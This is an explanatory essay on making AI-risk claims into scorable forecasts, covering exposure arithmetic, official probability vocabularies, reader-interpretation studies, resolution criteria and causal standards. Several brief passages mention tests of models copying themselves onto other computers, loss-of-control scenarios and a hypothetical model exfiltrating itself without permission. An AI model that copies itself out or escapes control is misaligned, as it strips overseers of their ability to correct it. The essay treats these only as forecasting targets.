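# Designing recurring, scorable forecasts of AI risk

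## Risk assessments, forecasts and exposure

An AI risk assessment is a published judgement of what could go wrong with AI, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments, scientific panels and AI companies now issue such assessments regularly, mostly in words rather than numbers. A forecast is narrower and gives the probability of a stated outcome by a stated date. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the probability with what happened and score the forecast, as meteorologists have long done for rain.

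Risk assessments can differ greatly from forecasts. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that real-world cases of AI being used to manipulate people exist but are not yet widespread, and that such use "may increase as capabilities improve".

To check that sentence at the end of 2027, a reader would have to decide what was supposed to increase, such as the number of campaigns or the number of people who change their minds, and whose count to use. The sentence gives no date, so a quiet 2027 would not rule out a later increase. It gives no probability either, and "may" is compatible with a flat trend. The same report later states that the risks from manipulation "could increase sharply", because of how models are trained and how much people come to depend on them, or could level off because the real world is complicated. This is even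 harder to prove wrong, because the two outcomes cover most of what might happen and "could" does not exclude the others.

Bengio and colleagues cite a figure that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. A forecast on the same subject might start from that figure and read: "There is a 30% probability that AI-generated items will make up at least 5% of the posts flagged as misleading on platform X during 2027, according to a count that research group Y publishes by 30 June 2028." The numbers in this example forecast are invented. The forecast has an outcome, a date, a probability and a rule for settling it, but it is a much narrower claim. It leaves out harms such as a chatbot flattering a lonely user into a delusion, which is closer to what researchers have come to worry about. Nearly every attempt to make a claim about AI risk checkable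 narrows the claim in this way.

### Who publishes assessments, and how often

The *International AI Safety Report* comes out about once a year. World leaders mandated it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its first two editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The second edition includes probabilities from outside studies. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that two years would bring as much AI progress as the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%.

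These numbers concern what AI will be able to do and how fast. Bengio and colleagues give no number for loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. They report that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others find even human extinction plausible.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is to inform a UN dialogue on AI governance in May 2027. The panel warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, but it attaches no date or number to that warning.

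Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published its first public overview of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on two years of testing and more than 30 systems. It describes what those systems could do and says it "should not be read as a forecast". National cyber agencies publish threat assessments at irregular intervals. The British assessments come closer to forecasting because they tie words such as "likely" to numerical ranges.

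Companies mostly publish frameworks and test results. A frontier AI safety framework sets out what a company will do if its models reach certain capabilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Some of these frameworks include risk matrices, which are grids that sort risks by likelihood and impact. Companies usually publish test results alongside a new model, in a system card or model card.

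Some of this reporting is now compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Developers must review their safety frameworks once a year and publish a transparency report, with catastrophic risk assessments, for each new frontier model, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Large developers must also send a state agency any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do this every three months "or other reasonable timeframe", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

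None of these duties requires a company to state a probability. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to, among other harms, the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. That definition includes an exact threshold that a forecast question could use, but it has "foreseeable and material" in place of a probability.

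Companies may sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to providers of the most capable models. Signatories assess risk at least every 12 months and report to the EU's AI Office on each model before placing it on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have a further year to comply, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code asks for estimates of risk, but the model reports go to a regulator, as do California's periodic summaries, so outsiders do not see the estimates and cannot score them.

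The rules may change again soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports new Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI labs, along with a revised federal bill.

Among periodic reports, the example of an author grading past predictions comes from an investor. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the ninth annual edition, Benaich (2026) describes making predictions every year and later grading them. Benaich highlights successes, such as the prediction that the chipmaker Nvidia would fail to acquire the chip designer Arm. Readers would also need to see the misses to judge the record, and these examples concern business and research more than harm. Still, the format can evidently be kept up on an annual schedule. A few forecasting projects also ask panels numerical questions about AI at regular intervals.

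### Risk, hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Bengio and colleagues define risk in their glossary as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, use a looser definition from risk science: uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something that people value. Research on AI often addresses only severity. Wilson and colleagues reviewed the metrics that researchers use to test AI hiring tools for unfairness. Only one of the 21 metrics could express a probability, and three quarters of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

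A hazard is an event or activity that can cause harm. Vulnerability is how easily a hazard harms the people or systems it reaches; in computer security, the word has a narrower meaning: a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Risk exposure is the harm a population stands to suffer over a period. It depends on the hazard, how many people or systems it can reach, and how well they are protected.

Take an imaginary chatbot that answers medical questions. Ten million people each ask it one question a week. One answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, which is the hazard. Of the people who get such an answer, 5% act on it without checking and come to harm, which measures their vulnerability. The chance that a given user comes to harm in a given week is therefore 1 in 200,000. The risk exposure of the whole population is

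10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.05 = 50 people harmed per week.

Now let the company improve its chatbot, so that a year later only one answer in 20,000 is dangerously wrong. The risk per question has halved. Over the same year, let the number of users grow by a factor of 3.5. That is a realistic rate: Bengio and colleagues report that ChatGPT went from 200 million weekly users to 700 million in about a year. The sum becomes

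35,000,000 × 1/20,000 × 0.05 = 87.5 people harmed per week.

The company's claim that its answers are twice as safe and a health ministry's claim that harm is up by 75% would both be true. Harm would have stayed at 50 people only if the error rate had fallen by the same factor as use grew, to one in 35,000.

Exposure can also grow without an increase in users. The AI Security Institute found that people increasingly entrust AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. An error rate that was tolerable when agents drafted emails does more harm when they transfer money.

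"The risk will rise" can mean at least two things. Failures per thousand uses can rise in the same year that the number of people harmed falls, or the reverse, so the forecaster has to choose which one to predict.

### Measurements, scenarios and ratings

Readers can easily mistake measurements of present capability for forecasts, because the measurements are given as percentages. The AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers. Success rates on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The 60% figure is a success rate on tasks that testers set, not the probability that an AI will escape. The institute had no evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

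A measured trend becomes a forecast only when somebody assumes that it will continue. In the same report, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, which it gave as an upper bound on the doubling time. At that pace, if a model could complete one-hour tasks in mid-2025, its successor a year later would complete tasks of just under three hours. In 2026 the institute reported that the length was doubling "every few months" and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. The earlier measurement was not necessarily wrong, but anyone who used it as a forecast would have underestimated the length of tasks that later models could complete.

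Scenarios describe possible outcomes without predicting any of them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote four for AI in 2030, reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 quickly but unreliably do a range of tasks that would take a person hours. If it continues, they do many professional tasks that might take a person a month. The OECD treats all four scenarios as plausible and gives no odds, and one of them will probably look about right whatever happens by 2030.

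This is fine for contingency planning, which is what scenarios are for. To turn them into a forecast, somebody would have to define boundaries between the four scenarios, perhaps using the length of task that AI can complete, and divide 100% among them. If a person gives 10% to stalling and 40% to continuing, their forecast can be scored against what happens.

Ratings such as "high" combine likelihood and severity in one word. A risk with a 1 in 10 chance each year of harming 100 people and a risk with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of harming 10,000 both harm ten people a year on average, and an assessor could reasonably give them the same rating. Yet ten years without harm would cast some doubt on the first probability and almost none on the second. Because the rating doesn't show which probability the assessor had in mind, no run of events can show whether the assessor judged the odds well.

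Ratings are useful for triggering action. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. One can defend that decision without believing that a biological attack was likely, and a forecast would not have replaced the decision.

### The case for keeping score

The argument for adding scored forecasts rests on two premises. The first is that people give better probabilities after they learn how their earlier ones compared with events. An analyst who writes "may increase" gets no such feedback, whatever happens.

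Readers need forecasters' track records to decide how much weight to give each source. AI experts put the probability of a sharp acceleration in AI progress at 20%, while superforecasters put it at 8%. A minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for it would want to know which group to trust, but without a history of scored forecasts on similar questions, the minister could judge them by little except reputation.

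Neither premise is obviously true of AI risk. Feedback on rare disasters is scarce, and people who do well on questions that resolve within a year may have no special insight into longer-term questions. Both premises can be tested, and the evidence follows.

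## Words of probability in official assessments

Nobody can score a forecast that calls an event "likely" until its author says what probability the word stands for. Estimative language is a fixed vocabulary of probability words, each tied to a numerical range. The idea grew out of a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia. American and British intelligence agencies now use such vocabularies, as does the UN's climate panel.

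### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, an intelligence official who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant.

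In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that the odds were around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant. One said about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest fell in between. This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had really agreed on any of them.

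Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, first chose 11 phrases for likelihood and assigned odds to each. They dropped that version because the evidence rarely supported such fine distinctions and the phrases could not convey them. Their second version started from the numbers and had five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and allowed no adjective in front of it. This ruled out "serious possibility", which suggests high odds without committing the writer to any.

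Kent also noticed that analysts combined hedges. They liked to write "we believe it likely", although "we believe" and "likely" each stood for about 75%. Taken literally, the combined phrase means 56% (0.75 × 0.75), little better than even, though the writer only wanted to sound modest.

Some colleagues admired the chart, and many laughed at it. Kent called those who opposed it on principle "poets", meaning people who thought that writing about uncertain matters could convey only a general sense. One of them accused Kent of trying to give language a "bogus precision". Kent eventually gave up on an official vocabulary and settled for nagging colleagues.

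*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the best-known case of a misunderstood phrase of probability. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable, and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

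The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA retrospective. Lasting rules came only after the 2002 estimate that wrongly credited Iraq with weapons of mass destruction. That estimate gave confidence levels for its judgements without explaining what the levels meant, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, and a directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, followed in 2007.

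### Three official scales

The current American scale comes from a later version of that directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets rules for all US intelligence agencies. The British scale is the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The scale below for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) comes from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

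| ODNI (US intelligence) | UK government (PHIA yardstick) | Mastrandrea and colleagues (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
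| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

Official assessments can describe the same probability in quite different words. A 60% chance is "likely" to a US or UK intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. A 42% chance is "unlikely" to the US analyst and a "realistic possibility" to the UK analyst, and a minister would probably react differently to the two phrases.

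The American bands meet end to end. The British ones have gaps between them, so a forecast of 7%, 22% or 50% belongs to no band. The IPCC's bands are nested, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely".

Nesting makes forecasts harder to score. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. When an outcome rated "likely" fails to occur, the score is 0.45 if the word meant 67% and 0.98 if it meant 99%, and the scorer can only guess which was intended. Mastrandrea and colleagues do tell authors who have enough information to give a numerical range or a full distribution instead of the words.

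### Likelihood and confidence

All three bodies distinguish the probability of an event from confidence, their term for the quality of the evidence behind that probability. Lawson (2026), in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*, contrasts a statistician who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads after a hundred flips with a pundit who gives 50:50 odds on a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Another hundred flips would barely change the statistician's estimate, but news of an injured player might lower the pundit's to 30%.

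British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. IPCC authors use five levels, based on the evidence, how consistent it is, and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn them that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", and that they should not use "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

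ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An invented example shows why: "We have low confidence that the group is likely to attack the power grid this year." One reader interprets this as a 55% to 80% probability of an attack, based on thin evidence. Another thinks the analysts doubt that an attack is likely, and infers a probability of perhaps 35%. If no attack comes, a forecast of 65% scores 0.42 and a forecast of 35% scores 0.12, so nobody can score the sentence without first choosing an interpretation. Two sentences would remove the ambiguity: "An attack on the power grid this year is likely (65%). Our evidence comes from a single source, and a second could move the figure to 40% or 85%."

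In 2017, US agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Its glossary listed 14 probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers cannot tell whether the National Security Agency thought this was less probable, or equally probable but supported by weaker evidence.

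### How readers understand the words

An official table helps only if readers interpret the words as it prescribes, and they generally don't. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, participants stated the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors had in mind. One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the official table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word.

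Wintle and colleagues measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a participant took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range was 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for readers who saw only words, 39% with the link, 40% with the hover text and 66% with the brackets. Only about half of the people with access to the link or the hover text ever used it.

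This measure gives low scores to readers whose ranges are narrower than the official one. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80%, but the overlap is only 60%. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) therefore recalculated the results as the share of each reader's range that lies inside the official band. Agreement rose to 51% with words alone, 60% with either the link or the hover text, and 82% with brackets. The scores depend a good deal on the measure, but under both measures brackets helped far more than a separate table, which is what intelligence agencies usually use.

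Readers interpreted the terms in climate reports less accurately. David Budescu and colleagues ran similar experiments with sentences from IPCC reports, and Wintle and colleagues summarise the results. Overlap with the official ranges was 18.5% for readers with a link to the table and 33.6% for readers who saw the numbers in the text. In another of these experiments, the average best estimate was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", so readers barely distinguished the two words. The nested bands may partly explain this, since few people would guess that "likely" extends to 100%.

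Readers in the intelligence experiment also disagreed more about negative words than positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is a problem for risk assessment because most catastrophes would be described with the negative words.

Report writers may not share the official meanings either. Wintle and colleagues report that Ho, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel asked intelligence analysts what numbers they attached to the terms in official lexicons, and concluded that the analysts' own conceptions did not match the official meanings.

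Readers can also misread ranges in brackets. In "it is likely [55–80%] that they will attack", the range defines the word "likely", but a reader may take it as the analyst's range for this particular attack. Mandel and Irwin point out that the analyst might have had 75–85% in mind, which straddles two official bands. They suggest dropping the words and printing only the analyst's own range. In an experiment they ran with 1,202 people using NATO's scale, ranges, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone.

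### How accurate the forecasts were

Clear language is of little use if the judgements behind it are poor. Intelligence agencies seldom check the accuracy of their forecasts, but one Canadian unit made this possible by printing numbers from 0/10 to 10/10 beside its words of probability. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 of the unit's forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011, using subject experts to establish what had happened. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

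The results were very good. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who always gave the overall frequency of the events in the set as the probability would have scored 0.240.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called probable happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called improbable happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple correction, such as reading 75% as 90%, would have cut the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. The same correction turns 10% into 0%, which helps narrow the average gap on ordinary geopolitical questions but would be reckless in forecasts of a catastrophe.

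Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), found no support for the idea that the analysts did well because they chose easy questions. Mandel and Barnes drew 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports but could code only 2,013, which were again accurate but underconfident.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose by expressing themselves in bands. They used 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. They replaced each number with the midpoint of its band, as if the forecaster had used a word, and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. The last three rows of the table use bands of equal width. Three bands correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two correspond to phrases such as "we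 judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not.

| Bands used for rounding | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands of ICD 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The huge percentages for superforecasters can mislead because they are proportions of very small errors. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, which runs from 0 to 14%, changes the forecast to 7% and the score to 0.005. That is 50 times worse but still excellent. Rounding to the ICD 203 bands loses much less accuracy because they are narrow at both ends of the scale, where superforecasters' precision is most valuable.

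### False precision

The usual objection to printing numbers is that they make analysts seem to know more than they do. The UK government says it uses words for this reason, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% could look overly precise. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading intelligence textbook quoted by Friedman and colleagues, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". A practitioner in The Cipher Brief finds even the seven American bands too fine and recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the framework.

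If forecasters had no information finer than a verbal band, rounding would not reduce their accuracy. It might even improve it by pulling overconfident forecasts back from the extremes. The objection is nearly right about the typical volunteer, who lost less than 1% in accuracy when forecasts were rounded to the ICD 203 bands. When Friedman and colleagues rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates into seven equal bands, the median score improved slightly. But the objection is wrong about superforecasters, who lost accuracy in every part of the scale, including the middle, where Lowenthal's example lies. An agency cannot know in advance which of its analysts are this good, and it will have trouble finding out if everyone has to round.

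The rounding study also understates how much accuracy is lost by using words, because it assumes that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its band. If readers' numbers instead scatter around the intended probability with standard deviation *s*, independently of the outcome, misreading adds *s*² to the average Brier score. Wintle and colleagues found an *s* of about 0.21 for "unlikely", which adds about 0.04. The average score in the tournament was 0.153, so misreading would make such a forecast more than a quarter worse, while rounding makes it less than 1% worse. The two studies used different people and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the loss in accuracy comes from how readers interpret the word.

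Numbers may still impress readers too much. The Canadian analysts feared at first that percentages would look like scientific measurements. According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that the analysts grew used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements as a result. That is one participant's account of how analysts reacted, and ministers may react differently. Still, an analyst who worries about false precision can write "about 30%, though one good source could move it to 15% or 50%", which conveys the uncertainty more openly than "unlikely" does.

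### Very small probabilities and undefined events

For AI risk, the most serious weakness of these scales is that they distinguish poorly between low probabilities. The British "remote chance" covers probabilities from just above zero to about 5%, so 0.01% and 4% get the same term although one is 400 times the other. For an accident that would kill a million people, the first means 100 expected deaths and the second 40,000. A government might reasonably ignore the first risk but make major changes to address the second. The American scale has no term for a chance below 1%. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for 0 to 1%, which separates 0.01% from 4% but still groups 0.01% with 0.9%.

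Better definitions of the existing words would not help much. Wintle and colleagues found that readers assign "almost no chance" a higher probability than its official range, and they suggest reserving some terms for very narrow ranges such as 0–1%. Forecasters can use numbers as low as they like, but the tournament provides little evidence on whether people can tell 0.01% from 0.1%, because about three quarters of its forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

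A vocabulary of probability words does not define the event being forecast either. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies the official yardstick to AI. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* gives a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will be more vulnerable to highly skilled attackers by 2027 if defences lag or stay the same. On the yardstick, that phrase means a probability between 40% and 50%. The yardstick does not specify which systems count as critical, or how much more vulnerable they must become for the forecast to be correct.

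ODNI asks analysts to be clear about the "likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome", but describing the outcome clearly is hard even for people who use numbers. The Canadian analysts generally tried to be as specific as they could, but about a fifth of their numerical forecasts still described events too loosely for the coders to determine whether the events had happened. Kent's board could have agreed in 1951 on a 65% chance of an attack on Yugoslavia that year and still argued at the end of the year about whether a raid across the border counted as an attack.

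## What makes a risk claim resolvable

Decision analysts can catch such disputes before they start with the clarity test, which Ronald Howard described in *Decision Analysis* (1988). The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and measuring instrument but has no judgement. An event is clearly defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what the question meant. "Will the Soviet bloc attack Yugoslavia in 1951?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as an attack. "Will at least 1,000 Soviet-bloc troops be in Yugoslavia at one time during 1951?" passes, or comes close.

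The people who settle real questions know much less than a clairvoyant, so two people who read the available evidence independently should also reach the same answer. With careful definitions, the question of whether any company's AI model will copy itself to an outside server without permission in 2027 could pass the clarity test. But a company might keep such an incident quiet, and then one reader would take the silence for a "no" while the other refused to answer.

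A claim is resolvable if it passes both tests. Its resolution criteria are the written rules that say what evidence settles it, and how.

Vague questions also make the forecasts themselves hard to interpret. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean that the driverless taxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. Two forecasters who give 80% and 30% may agree completely about Waymo's plans but read "expand" differently.

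### The parts of a question

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators act on AI-generated forecasts of catastrophe, and offers a five-part template for writing them. The template is meant to make forecasts as precise as the betting contracts on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Abaluck's worked example is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some other stated event happens. The first five rows below come from the template, and the last three are parts it lacks.

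| Part | Abaluck's example | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Whether two of the three safeguards listed as examples would be enough |
| Outcome and severity threshold | An AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people | Whether to count confirmed deaths or all deaths above the normal number |
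| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | Whether the incident or the millionth death must come by then |
| Scope | Anywhere in the world | Nothing |
| AI's causal role | Access to GPT-7 is "a but-for or substantial contributing factor" | What either phrase covers |
| Source of evidence | None | Whose death count, and whose finding about GPT-7 |
| Who decides | None | Who reads the evidence and rules on it |
| Fallback | None | What happens if the source disappears |

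The gaps in the first three rows are easy to close with another sentence each. The missing parts matter more, because an epidemic that killed a million people would produce several death counts and a long argument about its origin. A complete version might use the World Health Organization's count on a set date and name three judges in advance. If no count existed by then, the judges would use the median of the published estimates. If there were fewer than three estimates, they would annul the question, and nobody would get a score.

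People sometimes run into trouble because they didn't name a judge in advance. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what it meant to "regularly" sell something, or what counted as a restaurant. The dispute had to go to an arbiter when each side already knew which reading would win it the bet.

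Lists of what counts and what doesn't are tedious to read, but they prevent many arguments about how a question should resolve. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation that substantively regulates artificial intelligence. To count, the legislation had to contain binding rules aimed specifically at AI. Executive orders, non-binding guidelines and general privacy laws would not count.

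### What counts as caused by AI

Most claims about AI risk include a causal phrase, which is usually the hardest part to resolve. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether a major attack would use large language models "in some important way" before 2025. It resolved "no", and forecasters had put the chance close to zero. If a major attack had occurred, the dispute would have been about whether the models' role was "important".

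Lawyers have argued about causes for centuries, and question writers tend to borrow their terms:

- AI is a **but-for cause** if the harm would not have happened without it.
- It is a **substantial contributing factor** if it played a real part, even if something else might have caused the same harm.
- **Proximate cause** adds a limit on responsibility. As *Acting with AI* (2026) explains, a defendant's negligence must be the "foreseeable" cause of the injury.
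- The **primary cause** is whichever cause mattered most.

The but-for standard fails when two causes are each sufficient for the outcome. If two faulty software updates reach a power station on the same night and either alone would have shut it down, neither is a but-for cause. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes a system for auditing harm done by groups of AI agents, uses a legal standard that avoids this problem. Under that standard, a cause is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each faulty update is a necessary part of such a set, so both count as causes.

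Three invented cases show how much the standards differ. In the first, a fraudster clones a young man's voice and phones his grandmother, who sends $9,000 for bail. In the second, an engineer at a power company asks an AI system to write a patch for the control software, and a colleague approves it. A storm brings down a line, the patched software mishandles the fault, and two million people lose power. In the third, a man spends weeks asking a chatbot about explosives and then carries out a bombing.

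| Case | But for the AI | Substantial contributing factor | Proximate cause | Primary cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | Unknown for any one victim | Yes | Arguable | No, the fraudster |
| AI-written patch | Depends on the comparison | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
| Chatbot research | Only if he could not have learned it elsewhere | Depends on what it told him | Probably not | No, the bomber |

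Fraudsters were impersonating relatives long before voice cloning, so a grandmother defrauded by a cloned voice might have paid anyway. Suppose that a call in a stranger's voice fools 2% of people and a call in a cloned voice fools 5%, including everyone the stranger would have fooled. Then 60% of the cloned voice's victims lost their money because of the clone, but nobody can say which ones. That fraction could help resolve a question about total losses, but not one about whether AI caused a particular fraud.

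Whether the patch was a but-for cause of the power failure depends on the alternative. With a sound patch, the failure would not have happened. A patch by a tired human engineer might have had the same bug, and with no patch at all, the original flaw would have remained. Howard's clairvoyant could not settle the question, because he knows everything that will happen but not what would have happened otherwise. A but-for question therefore has to specify the alternative, and even then the answer is an estimate.

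Proximate cause is a poor test for forecasts because it concerns a defendant's conduct, and a forecast usually has no defendant. In the cloned-voice case, the answer may be different for the fraudster than for the company that sold the cloning software. Deliberate human acts complicate the test further. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer might argue that a user who bypasses a model's safeguards breaks the chain of causation. In the bombing case, a court might accept that argument from the chatbot's developer, but a government worried about chatbots would still want to count the attack.

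"Primary cause" is the worst of the four for scoring because it requires ranking causes, and people's rankings shift with how a case is described. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people judged the part of an AI system that takes actions to be more of a cause than the language model inside it. Two judges who knew the same facts about the power failure could still disagree about whether the primary cause was the patch, the colleague who approved it or the storm.

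Abaluck's phrase joins two standards with "or", so an event counts if it meets either. An event can therefore count even if the AI was only a trivial but-for cause. For example, if a bomber met his accomplice at a café that GPT-7 had recommended, the attack might not have happened without GPT-7, so it might count.

The choice of standard can change a forecast substantially. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an "AI-driven" event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which might count as AI-driven under one standard but not another. When the institute asked what share of all catastrophic risk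 came from AI, some respondents argued that AI was becoming so entangled with everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others disagreed. Forecasts may therefore differ partly because forecasters interpret "driven" differently.

For a recurring forecast, "substantial contributing factor" is probably the best choice if a named investigator makes the finding and the question lists examples. The question could count an event if the official report finds that AI produced the code, voice or instructions used in it, and exclude an event if AI only translated messages or repeated what a search engine would have shown. This would reduce the number of borderline cases but not eliminate them.

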